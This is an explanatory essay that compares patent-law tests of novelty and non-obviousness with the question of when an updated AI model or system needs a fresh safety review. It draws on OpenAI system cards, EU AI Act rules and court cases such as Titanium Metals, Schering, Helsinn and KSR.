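# Legal tests for novelty as models for deciding when an AI system needs a fresh safety review

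## What is a novelty test, and why might AI oversight need one?

A novelty test is a rule that decides whether something counts as new by comparing it with what already exists. Patent offices apply one before they grant a patent, and product regulators apply others when a manufacturer changes a product that has already passed its checks. AI developers and regulators now face a similar problem. A safety review examines a model at one point in time, but the developer then keeps changing it, and somebody has to decide whether the old review still covers the changed model.

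For example, on July 9, 2026, OpenAI released three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, along with a safety report, known as a system card. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated all three "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, and a High rating brings extra safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT under the same names. The July versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the company told the two versions of Sol apart by month.

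OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a second card subtitled "August Updates", addresses whether the July review still held for the August models, relying mostly on new tests and partly on inference. OpenAI reran most of the biology tests. It skipped one because two of the three tests for the highest risk level had already scored below the threshold and the third could not have changed the outcome. The cybersecurity results came from "near-final, representative checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved shortly before its completion. OpenAI did not run the self-improvement tests, on the ground that Sol's capabilities were similar to those of the July release "across several intelligence evaluations".

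That last step is in effect a novelty test. OpenAI compared the new model with the reviewed one, found little difference, and let the earlier finding stand. It may well have been right. But at the start of the same card, OpenAI calls the model "more capable", this time comparing it with GPT-5.5 Instant, which the August versions replaced in ChatGPT. On a test of medical work by clinicians, Sol scored 54.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 38.4. Both descriptions can be true because they use different baselines, so the choice of baseline largely determines whether a model counts as new.

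Cases like this come up often. In September 2026, 9to5Mac listed OpenAI's recent releases, including GPT-5.1 the previous November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days apart, and several more before GPT-5.6 in July. By October 7, OpenAI had published another dated update card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Repeating every test for each release would be slow and expensive, but without any new tests, the review would describe a model that nobody uses any more.

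Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, consider the related problem of what to tell users when an AI system changes. People learn through use when to trust a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing. Yet telling them about every change would make the few that matter easy to miss, and stopping updates would leave the system outdated as the world changes. The reasoning applies fairly directly to safety review, which also needs a rule for deciding which changes matter.

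### The six parts of a novelty test

Any such rule has to settle six things. Suppose a school approves a bakery's oat biscuits after checking that they are safe for children with nut allergies, and the bakery later changes them.

1. The baseline: the set of existing things with which the school compares the new biscuit. This could be the biscuit it originally checked, or last month's batch. If it is last month's batch, the bakery can travel a long way in small steps.
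2. The unit compared. The school could look at the recipe alone, or at the biscuit as it reaches the child, kitchen and packaging included. A recipe can stay the same while the bakery moves into a kitchen that handles walnuts.
3. The measure of difference: the list of ingredients, the taste, or a laboratory test for nut protein.
4. The size of difference that counts. Any change at all might be enough, or only one that pushes nut protein above a set amount.
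5. Who decides, and who bears the burden of proof. If nobody can tell whether the change matters, either the biscuit stays on the menu or it comes off.
6. What follows: a complete new check, a test for nuts only, or a note to parents.

In the August case, OpenAI decided all six parts itself. It chose the July release as the baseline for self-improvement, chose the tests, judged the scores similar, and concluded that no further testing was needed.

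European Commission guidance measures a change to a model by the computing power used to make it, usually with a threshold of one third of that used for the original training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

Even with a good way to measure change, someone must decide how large a change has to be to require a new review. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a worked example in which fine-tuning, a round of further training, cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. That is a large drop, and someone's safety could depend on those recommendations. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but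 it sets no numerical threshold, so a lawyer still has to judge whether the percentages are enough evidence of one.

The lowest threshold for the size of a change comes from medicine. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) advises developers of medical AI to treat any modification as a new iteration of the model, though a few lines later it says "any material change", which is a looser rule. The low threshold is workable because developers only have to repeat the original measurements, not rebuild the whole ethical evaluation. The EU AI Act has a higher threshold and a heavier consequence. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, a substantially modified high-risk system becomes a "new" system in law and needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned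 and had assessed at the outset do not count. It therefore makes little sense to call a trigger strict or lax without considering how much review it requires.

### Capability thresholds and novelty triggers

Much of AI safety policy relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model must get stronger safeguards or closer review. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that releasing it would require stronger safeguards. A novelty trigger instead requires review when a model is new or newly changed, so it depends on how much the model differs from what somebody reviewed rather than on how able it is.

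Measuring how much a model has changed can give a different result from checking whether it has crossed a capability threshold. For example, a hacking test might be marked out of 100, with the threshold at 60. A model that scored 20 at its review and 50 after an update has changed a great deal without crossing the threshold, while one that went from 59 to 61 has crossed it despite barely changing.

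The second model also shows where OpenAI's August reasoning could fail. If an earlier model was far below the line, it is sound to infer that a similar model is also below it. That inference is worth very little if the earlier model was close to the line.

A model's behaviour can also change while its abilities stay the same. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), responses that fell short of what the company wanted dropped by 65 to 80%. A threshold for hacking or biology abilities would not detect such a change, however large, but a novelty trigger based on behaviour would. That trigger would prompt a review for an improvement as readily as for a deterioration, which some will consider a defect.

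The August card contains a small example of the opposite. In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol's rate of acceptable responses was 0.901, down from 0.967 for the ChatGPT model it replaced, a decline OpenAI reported as statistically significant. The company said it had seen no increase in bad responses in trials with live users and would look into the discrepancy. None of this affected the risk ratings, which cover other things.

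Some companies use both kinds of rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose policy sets critical capability levels and also promises a further risk assessment of later versions that have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The evaluators object that by the time anyone notices a jump in ability, the safeguards may already be inadequate, and they would prefer frequent, regular testing.

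The promise is also somewhat circular, because the developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. The policy addresses this by using evaluations that include automated benchmarks as a screen. This saves effort and is reasonable as long as the screen detects the kinds of change that the full assessment is meant to find.

### How developers make and change a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how the computer uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. In the first large training run, the developer's computers gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP.

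Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with much less compute, to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code. Even so, the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that gains in ability come increasingly from work done after the initial training. A rule that covered only the initial training would therefore miss a growing share of what makes models more capable.

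A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Merging blends the weights of several models into one. When a company has published its weights, anyone with the skill can make these changes, and then make more changes to the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety evaluation covers one specific artifact, and that what people actually run differs more from that artifact with each generation of copies.

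Plain retraining raises the same difficulty. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that tests of one saved copy do not describe the next retrained version, and that a declared level of accuracy should therefore apply to the procedure that produces the copies. Under this unusual baseline, a regulator would compare the new model with what the approved procedure could be expected to produce.

### Model and system

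Many changes to an AI product leave the model's weights the same. A company can rewrite the standing instructions given to the model, connect a search tool, or tighten a filter. Whether the "model" has then changed depends on where the model ends. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 official, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found the usual definitions vague about this boundary. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

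Applied to common changes, the definition gives these results:

| What the developer changes | Does the model change, for Sun and colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Yes |
| Adapter attached to the weights | Yes |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | No |
| Database from which the system looks up documents | No |
| Temperature (a setting that affects which words the system picks) | No |
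| Filter on inputs or outputs | Sometimes, if the filter has trained parameters |
| Memory or tools of an AI agent | No, these belong to the system |

The boundary matters because a system can become more capable while its underlying model stays the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more parallel computing on each answer. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could affect the risk.

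An earlier Pro release had started an argument over that practice. In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that the system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the stronger Pro. They had come to the subject by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and saw the scores rise markedly. Commenters pointed out that Pro was probably the same weights with added software that gathers several attempts and selects the best. The two accepted the correction but kept their recommendations.

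By then there was little dispute about the facts. If safety reviews apply to models, Pro was nothing new and the existing card covered it, but if they apply to whole systems, a more capable one had been released to the public without its own published review. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had taken the second view of an earlier Pro release, arguing that the term "system card" implies that more than the model matters.

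For judging misuse, the system looks like the better unit to review because it is what users have access to. But then every edited prompt becomes a candidate for review. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 suggests a way to limit the extra reviews. The company generally relied on the base model's results for the Pro setting, but ran the biology tests on Pro separately because the model was already near the High threshold in that area.

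Developers' labels do not help locate the boundary between a model and the system around it. Sun and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the surrounding product, while OpenAI moved from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4. They explicitly leave open how large a modification must be to produce a new model under their definition.

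AI agents use tools and keep a memory from step to step, so most of what changes may lie outside the weights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers keep dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings, and compare its behaviour with the baseline from the original assessment. These checks could still miss a change in use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system built for a low-stakes purpose that somebody moves into a high-risk area. New legal duties may then apply even if every component is the same, so a baseline for AI probably has to record the approved use as well as the system itself.

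### Who wants to be new

A patent applicant wants the examiner to find the invention new, because only new inventions can be patented, while the seller of a regulated product usually wants it found not to be new, because newness brings tests, cost and delay. An AI company has both motives. It wants customers to see its model as an improvement worth paying for, and it wants reviewers to see the model as similar to an earlier one, because a similar model needs less review. Patent law developed to guard against applicants who exaggerate how different their work is. Anyone who borrows its methods for AI oversight has to apply the same suspicion to claims that little has changed.

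## How does patent law decide that an invention is new?

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Because this is a heavy restriction on everyone else, patent offices grant patents only for things the public did not already have. An examiner checks whether any single earlier disclosure already contains every element of the claimed invention. If one does, the invention is "anticipated", meaning it is not new, and the applicant cannot patent it, however clever or useful it is.

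The American rule is in the U.S. Code under *Conditions for patentability; novelty* (35 U.S.C. 102). The European rule is *Article 54 Novelty* of the European Patent Convention, which the European Patent Office (EPO) applies. The two rules differ in places, but examiners follow much the same steps under both.

### The steps of the test

The examiner first sets a cutoff date, normally the day the applicant filed, because only what came earlier can count against the invention. American law exempts certain disclosures made in the year before that date, so an inventor who describes the work at a conference in March can usually still file that autumn. Article 54 of the European Patent Convention has no such exemption.

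The examiner then collects the prior art. Under Article 54, this is everything made available to the public before the date, by written or oral description, by use, or in any other way. Lectures and products in shops both count. The American definition is similar but also includes things "on sale", which caused the dispute over secret sales described below. Both laws add earlier patent applications that were still unpublished on the date. The baseline therefore includes other people's work from anywhere in the world, whereas OpenAI's baseline in August was a single earlier release of its own.

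The examiner next turns to the claim, the sentence in a patent that defines what the owner may stop others from doing, and splits it into elements. Each element is a component, a step or a characteristic of the invention.

Finally, the examiner looks for one disclosure that contains all of the elements. According to American court rulings quoted by JD Supra, the elements must be arranged as they are in the claim, and a reader may not assemble them from separate teachings. The wording need not match, according to BlueIron IP's copy of the US Patent Office's manual. In July 2025 the Paris division of Europe's Unified Patent Court applied much the same standard. IPPT's *Article 54* reports that the court required the invention to appear "directly and unambiguously in one single piece of prior art", with identical elements in the same arrangement.

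The disclosure must also be enabling, meaning that it gives a skilled person enough information to make the invention. A novelist who mentions a pill that cures baldness does not prevent a chemist from patenting one later.

### A worked claim chart

Suppose an inventor claims a travel mug with four elements. The examiner finds two earlier documents, a shop catalogue showing a mug with a temperature display on its side and a magazine article about a glass teapot with a light in its lid. The examiner compares both with the claim in a table, which lawyers call a claim chart.

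| Element of the claim | Catalogue | Magazine article |
|---|---|---|
| Double-walled steel body | Yes | No |
| Screw-on lid | Yes | No |
| Temperature sensor in the base | Yes | Yes |
| Light in the lid that turns green at 60°C | No | Yes |

The mug is new because the catalogue lacks the light and the article lacks the steel body and the screw-on lid. Together they describe every feature of the mug, but the examiner may not combine them when judging novelty. A separate requirement, non-obviousness, covers whether a designer would naturally have put the teapot's light on the mug.

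If the claim left out the light, the catalogue would anticipate it. Adding elements therefore makes a claim more likely to pass the novelty test, but it also makes the patent less valuable, because the owner of the four-element claim cannot stop a rival from selling the mug without a light.

American judges can check the result with the rule "that which would literally infringe if later in time anticipates if earlier". The examiner imagines that the old product came onto the market after the patent. If selling it would then infringe the claim, the claim is not new.

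### Numerical ranges

Many claims describe an invention by quantities, and the comparison then depends on how wide a range the applicant claims. In 1974 two employees of the Titanium Metals Corporation of America applied to patent a titanium alloy that resisted corrosion in hot brine. Their broadest claim covered about 0.6 to 0.9% nickel and 0.2 to 0.4% molybdenum, with at most 0.2% iron and the rest titanium.

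The Patent Office found a three-page Russian article from 1970 about alloys of the same metals. Its text did not describe the claimed alloy, but one point on one of its graphs corresponded to 0.75% nickel and 0.25% molybdenum. The article did not mention corrosion. A trial judge ordered the Patent Office to grant the patent, apparently because the inventors had discovered so much that the Russian metallurgists had not.

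The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, reversed that order in *Titanium Metals Corporation of America v. Donald W. Banner* (1985). The judges did not doubt that the inventors had discovered useful things, but the inventors had claimed the alloys themselves, and at least one of those alloys was old. When a claim covers a range, a single earlier example inside the range anticipates it. Corrosion resistance did not make the alloys new, because the Russian alloy had the same property whether or not anybody had measured it. The article also met the enablement requirement, since the company's own expert testified that he could use its information to make the alloys by at least three techniques.

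By this reasoning, an AI model does not become new when a user finds a new use for it. The ruling on ranges also suggests that the result will depend on how coarsely a regulator describes models. If the description is "scores between 60 and 90 on a hacking test", one earlier model with a score of 70 means that later models in that range are not new, while a description by exact score would make almost every model new.

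### Properties that nobody had noticed

The titanium inventors had discovered a property of a known alloy, but in *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals* (2003), the Federal Circuit considered a substance that nobody had known about. Schering owned a 1981 patent on loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin. When a patient swallows loratadine, the body converts it into another compound, DCL, which also relieves allergies without causing drowsiness. Schering patented DCL in 1987. After the loratadine patent expired, other companies wanted to sell cheap copies of the drug, and Schering sued them under the DCL patent because every patient who took a copy would produce DCL.

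The 1981 patent did not mention DCL, but the court held that it anticipated the two DCL claims at issue, under a doctrine called inherent anticipation. Under this doctrine, an earlier disclosure counts as containing whatever necessarily results from following it, even if nobody recognised the result at the time. The 1981 patent explained how to give loratadine to patients, and patients who take loratadine produce DCL in their bodies. There was strong evidence that this always happens, since DCL was measurable in all 144 patients in thirteen of Schering's own studies and all 864 patients in twenty-one studies that the other companies put forward.

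The doctrine applies only when the result is necessary, and WilmerHale's *Anticipation by Inherency* stresses that a mere possibility is not enough. The Federal Circuit also distinguished a 1964 case about an isotope of americium. An older nuclear process might have produced the isotope, but at most a billionth of a gram in forty tons of radioactive material. Nobody could have detected that amount, so the older process did not anticipate the isotope.

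Schering asked the full court to rehear *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals* (2003), and two judges dissented when the court refused. Judge Pauline Newman distinguished a known product with an unknown property, like the Russian alloy, from a product whose existence was unknown. She thought the second kind was new by any ordinary meaning of the word. Judge Alan Lourie objected that the 1981 patent contained only a boilerplate passage on dosage, and that treating that passage as instructions for making DCL would rule out virtually all patents on compounds that the human body makes from drugs.

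The panel mainly worried that the public might lose the right to use an old drug in the old way. That is a good reason to rule against Schering, but it does not obviously require calling DCL old. Newman would have held that Schering could not stop people from doing what the expired patent taught, and the generic companies would still have won.

The panel noted that a skilled drafter could still claim DCL in pure, isolated form, in a pill, or as part of a method of treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had also separately approved DCL as a medicine, under the brand name Clarinex, even though the compound itself was too old to patent (Wilcox, 2003).

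An AI model may likewise have abilities that nobody has found. On the *Schering* approach, an ability that was in the model all along is not new, and discovering it would not set off a review. This makes sense when the aim is to protect what the public already has, but it would be a serious defect in a safety rule, because the discovery is exactly when people would want to look again. A novelty trigger would need a separate provision for new knowledge about an old model. (How anyone could detect such abilities is a question of measurement.)

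### Secret sales

Helsinn, a Swiss company, was developing palonosetron, a drug for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. During the trials, Helsinn gave MGI Pharma the right to sell two doses in the United States, 0.25 mg and 0.75 mg, if the FDA approved them. The contracts stated the doses and required MGI to keep Helsinn's information confidential. The companies announced the deal, and MGI filed copies of the contracts with the financial regulator after blacking out the doses.

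Helsinn first applied for a patent on the doses nearly two years later, in January 2003. When Teva, a maker of generic drugs, wanted to sell the 0.25 mg dose, Helsinn sued. Teva replied that Helsinn had put the dose on sale more than a year before applying, too early for the American grace period to cover the sale.

The trial court sided with Helsinn because the public had never learned the dose. The Federal Circuit reversed, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Federal Circuit in *Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharm. USA, Inc.* (2019) that a sale can count against a patent even when the buyer has to keep the invention secret. Congress had recently added "or otherwise available to the public" to the end of the statutory list, which might suggest that everything on the list has to be public. The Court considered this too small a change to overturn the settled meaning of "on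 sale".

The rule, which Patent Progress' *"On Sale" Means What It Says* (2019) traces to the Patent Act of 1836, also has a practical purpose. Without it, a drug company could sell its product for years and apply for a patent only when a competitor came close to working out how to make it. In Europe, Article 54 has no separate clause about sales, so a sale defeats novelty only if it made the invention available to the public.

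AI companies also supply models privately before a public launch. If a review rule followed *Helsinn*, the duty to review would begin with the first commercial deal, which seems right, since a private customer can misuse a model too. Using the same rule to choose the baseline would be a mistake, because a company could then compare its next model against one that no outside reviewer had seen.

### Products that nobody could copy

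Sometimes a product is openly on sale but its maker keeps secret how it is made. One example is ENGAGE 8400, a commercial plastic that Borealis cited when it challenged a competitor's European patent, held by Mitsui Chemicals, on a sealing material for solar cells. Both sides agreed that the plastic's exact manufacturing method was not public and that copying such a complex polymer exactly was not straightforward.

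Mitsui argued that the plastic was therefore not prior art at all. It relied on an earlier EPO opinion, G 1/92, which said that a product's composition is prior art when a skilled person can analyse "and reproduce" the product. Mitsui also argued that whoever first tells the public how to make such a product deserves a reward, even if the product is already on sale.

In *G 0001/23* (2025), the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest judicial body, rejected the view that a product must be reproducible to count as prior art. It argued that this requirement would lead to an absurd result. To reproduce a product, a skilled person needs starting materials. Those materials would also have to be reproducible, as would whatever they are made from. The chain ends with materials such as crude oil or the chemical elements, which a chemist can only take from nature. Because every product depends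 on materials that nobody can make from scratch, nothing would qualify as prior art.

The Board concluded that buying a product is a sufficient way of obtaining it. All the properties that somebody could have analysed became public when the product went on sale, even if nobody analysed them. The Board compared them to a library publication that no reader has borrowed. It also took up Borealis's example that adding lemon juice to a glass of Coca-Cola does not become inventive merely because the recipe is secret and nobody outside the company can make the drink.

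The Board left open whether a property counts if finding it would take an unreasonable amount of work. It did say that each version of a changing product is a separate disclosure and remains prior art after its maker withdraws it. Proving what an old version contained may be hard, however.

This is probably the closest of these precedents to a commercial AI model, which customers can use but cannot inspect or rebuild. On the Board's reasoning, the baseline includes the model and everything outsiders could have measured by using it, but not its hidden weights. Each update would be a separate item. Nobody can test a version after the company has shut it down, so someone needs to record its behaviour while it is still running. The question the Board left open would also matter, because some abilities appear only after weeks of expert effort.

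### Strict, predictable and easy to pass

In all these cases the judges argued about what a claim covered or what an earlier disclosure contained. They did not argue about how large a difference has to be, because any difference is enough to defeat anticipation. The test is fairly predictable mainly because an examiner only has to decide whether a difference exists, not whether it is important.

This is also why the test is easy to pass. The titanium application included a narrower claim, to an alloy with exactly 0.8% nickel and 0.3% molybdenum. The Russian alloy had 0.75% and 0.25%. On appeal, the Patent Office's lawyer suggested rounding the Russian figures to one decimal place, which would have made the two alloys identical. The Federal Circuit refused, partly because the argument came too late and partly because an earlier disclosure anticipates only what it discloses exactly. A difference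 of 0.05 percentage points in each metal was therefore enough to avoid anticipation. The court still found the claim obvious, because a metallurgist would have expected such similar alloys to behave alike.

Patent law's novelty test can treat trivial changes as new because the non-obviousness requirement excludes many of them and because a claim with an extra element gives its owner a narrower right. If AI oversight used the same test, and exempted a system from review only when it was identical to a version already reviewed, practically every update would require a new review.

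### Can a computer make the comparison?

This comparison looks mechanical enough to automate. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty et al., 2026) tested how well language models could do it, using 3,658 claims from European applications, mostly in computing and telecommunications. Each claim was paired with the earlier document that the EPO examiner had considered closest to it. Half were original claims that the examiner had rejected as not new, and half were versions that the EPO had eventually granted, usually after the applicant had added elements. A model had to classify each claim as new or not new compared with the document, and identify which elements were new and which passages disclosed the others.

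The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave the right verdict on 69.1% of the test claims when it made the whole comparison in one go. Averaging several attempts raised this to 70.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A much simpler program did better, scoring 75.2% after being trained on the text of the claims alone, without being given the earlier documents. It had evidently learned to recognise claims that applicants had amended. To find the clues, the researchers built a simpler statistical model, which relied on words such as "wherein" and "characterized", the number of elements, and even punctuation. They had already removed the most obvious clue, length, by matching the rejected and granted claims. The language models do not seem to have used these shortcuts. The best one still scored 65.1% on 278 claims that the simple program had got wrong.

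The researchers also had the models examine each element separately and then combine the results, which is closer to what a human examiner does with a claim chart. The best model's score for finding the new elements, which penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 44.7 to 59.7 out of 100, but its accuracy on the overall verdict fell to 63.3%.

Part of the explanation may be that small errors accumulate. The claims had about six elements on average, and a claim is old only if the document discloses every one of them. A model that judged each element correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would recognise all six elements of an old claim only about 74% of the time. A smaller model did lean towards calling claims new, and did so for 88.5% of them. But the best model leaned the other way and called only 30.2% new, so accumulated errors cannot fully explain the results. Even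 when given the passages that the examiner had cited, the smaller model was only 61.6% accurate, so finding the right passages was not the main obstacle either.

These results suggest using such a tool to show an examiner where the new element probably is, and leaving the verdict to the examiner. Stronger models may well do better. Knappich and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, because patent offices handle confidential applications and cannot easily send them to an outside company. They also did not measure how often human examiners agree on the same claims, so it is hard to say how far 70% falls short of human performance.

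## How does patent law tell a trivial change from a real one?

One of the titanium claims passed the novelty test but failed a second test, called non-obviousness in the United States and inventive step in Europe. An invention fails this test if its difference from the prior art would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The examiner may combine several earlier disclosures, which is not allowed in the novelty test, and must judge how much a difference matters as well as whether one exists.

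### How the second test grew

Thomas Jefferson sat on the board that granted the first American patents. The board decided that a change of material or shape did not earn a patent, so nobody could patent a comb for being made of iron instead of horn, or a hat for being round instead of three-cornered. These rules were not written into the statute, which until 1952 required only that an invention be new and useful.

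Courts developed a test for trivial changes. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the substitution took no more skill than "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" already had.

Judges came to call the quality that a trivial change lacks "invention", although the Supreme Court conceded in 1891 that nobody could define the word in a way that helped to decide a case. In 1941 the Court wrote that a device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". It later dismissed the phrase as a rhetorical flourish, but some lower courts had taken it to refer to the inventor's state of mind. On that reading, a chemist who thought of a drug in a sudden insight would have a better claim to a patent than one who found it through ten years of trials.

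Congress set the test in section 103 of the Patent Act of 1952. An inventor cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, at the time of invention, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Under the same section, it does not matter whether the inventor reached the invention through long work or sudden insight.

### Ploughs and spray bottles

In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), the Supreme Court explained how to apply section 103. A court first establishes what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and how much skill an ordinary practitioner has. It then decides whether the difference would have been obvious to that practitioner. Circumstantial evidence can help, such as strong sales, long-standing demand in the industry, or others' failed attempts to make the product.

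Graham's invention was a clamp that let the shank of a plough ride up over buried rocks and spring back. He already had a patent on one such clamp, and the second differed mainly in that the shank and the hinge plate had swapped places. In court he argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The judges replied that any skilled person who wanted more flex would have made the same swap. They also distrusted the argument because Graham had not mentioned flexing to the Patent Office and his own expert called it "not a great factor".

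In a companion case about an insecticide sprayer, the circumstantial evidence for the patent was stronger. The manufacturer Calmar had tried without full success to design a sprayer that could be shipped on the bottle without leaking. Cook Chemical's design did so and sold widely. But to get its patent, Cook had narrowed its claims to a particular seal and a slight gap under the cap, and a 1953 patent on pouring spouts already showed a very similar seal. Cook objected that pouring spouts were a different field. The Court answered that the problem was how to close a container, whatever it held, so a designer should have looked at spouts too. Defining the problem this broadly widened the range of earlier designs against which the sprayer was judged, and Cook lost its patent.

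### The accelerator pedal

Many inventions look easy once explained, and in *Graham* the Supreme Court warned judges against such hindsight. To guard against it, the Federal Circuit treated a combination of old elements as obvious only if a challenger could point to some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them, whether in the prior art, the nature of the problem or the knowledge of skilled people.

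The safeguard failed in a dispute over accelerator pedals. Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. When its rival KSR added a sensor to its own adjustable pedal, Teleflex sued. An earlier patent, Asano, disclosed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and another, Smith, explained that a sensor should sit on a fixed part so that its wires would not wear out. The Federal Circuit still did not find the combination obvious on that evidence. The judges thought a designer interested in sensors had no reason to consult Asano, which addressed the different problem of keeping the force needed to press the pedal constant.

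The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007). It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. If a need is known and there are only a few predictable ways to meet it, trying them is ordinary work. Examiners still have to explain why they think somebody would have combined the elements, but they no longer have to find that reason in a document.

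This made the test's results harder to predict, but the rigid version had favoured applicants who claimed steps so routine that nobody had written them down. Much engineering knowledge goes unwritten for this reason, probably including much of what AI developers know about adjusting their models.

The inventor had left Asano out of the application, so the patent examiner never saw it and allowed the claim because it included a fixed pivot, which Asano had already disclosed. A reviewer who relies on a developer to supply the earlier models for comparison risks missing a relevant one in the same way.

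### The European method

The European Patent Office controls hindsight by making examiners work forward from what already existed. Its problem-and-solution method has four steps:

1. Choose the closest prior art, the single disclosure that offers the most promising starting point. Usually it has a similar use and needs the fewest changes.
2. Identify how the claim differs from it, and what technical effect the difference has.
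3. State the problem as the task of changing the closest prior art to get that effect, without hinting at the answer.
4. Decide whether a skilled person with that problem *would* have arrived at the invention. It is not enough that the person *could* have done so.

The travel mug in the claim chart above differs from the closest prior art, the catalogue mug, only in having a light in the lid. The light lets a drinker see from above when the tea is cool enough, so the problem is how to make the temperature visible from above. A mug designer would probably look at teapots, and the magazine article describes a teapot with exactly this light, so the mug is obvious even though it is new.

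The answer would change if the article had warned that steam ruins any light in a closed lid, and the inventor had found a way to make one survive. A designer could still have tried the light, but the warning would have given them a reason not to.

Much depends on how the examiner describes the problem in the third step. If it is "how to put a light in the lid", the problem already includes the solution, but if it is "how to make a better mug", almost nothing is obvious.

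### The skilled person and the surprising result

The skilled person is imaginary, so judges must define what this person knows. In the pedal case, the trial court specified a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with pedal controls. A more expert person would find more changes obvious, so fewer inventions would qualify for a patent.

An unexpected result is good evidence that even such a person would not have thought of the invention. *KSR* cites the inventor Adams, who built a battery with water instead of the usual acid and with different electrodes. He had exchanged known parts for other known parts, but earlier publications had warned against electrodes of that type and the battery worked in a way nobody expected, so the Supreme Court upheld the patent in 1966. Three years later it rejected a patent on a paving machine with a built-in heater, because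 the paver and the heater each did what they had always done. Earlier warnings are particularly useful against hindsight because they date from before anyone knew the answer.

Something similar could work for AI. A developer could record what it expects an update to do, and a test result well outside that prediction would be a reason for a new safety review. A result that matches the prediction would not show that a review is unnecessary, since expected changes can be dangerous too. If more training predictably makes a model better at hacking, the improvement would be obvious in the patent sense but would still matter to a safety reviewer.

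### New patents on old drugs

Drug companies have strong reasons to find out how small a patentable change can be. When the patent on a successful molecule expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap generic copies. By then, the original company may have patented a new dose, coating or method of use, which critics call evergreening. *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing* gives the example of a company that put an existing coated pill, whole, inside a capsule that had no effect.

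Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, tried to count such patents. By her 2018 figures, which she repeats in Arnold Ventures' *Evergreening Stunts Competition, Costs Consumers and Taxpayers*, 78% of the drugs associated with new patents were existing drugs. She describes many of the changes as slight and often trivial. The percentage alone cannot establish that, because it includes real improvements to old drugs. It also does not show whether any patent kept a competitor out.

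Defenders of follow-on patents focus on this last point. Lietzan and Acri, in *Solutions Still Searching for a Problem*, argue that the relevant date is when a drug's first generic arrives, and that researchers should find out what determined that date. According to Medical Xpress (2022), they checked 274 drugs in Feldman's database and found that in every case generics had arrived before the listed patents expired. IPWatchdog's *Policymakers Are Falling for a Drug-Pricing Myth* (2026) adds that generics typically appear 12 to 14 years after a new drug's approval, and that this interval has been stable for decades.

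Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose the patent on a molecule expires in year 12, a patent on its coating expires in year 20, and the first generic arrives in year 15. Counting to the last expiry date suggests eight extra years of monopoly, while the defenders can say that the generic arrived five years before that date. If the coating patent caused the whole delay, it held back the generic by three years, which neither figure measures. A generic of the original pill also doesn't help much if doctors have already moved their patients to the new version.

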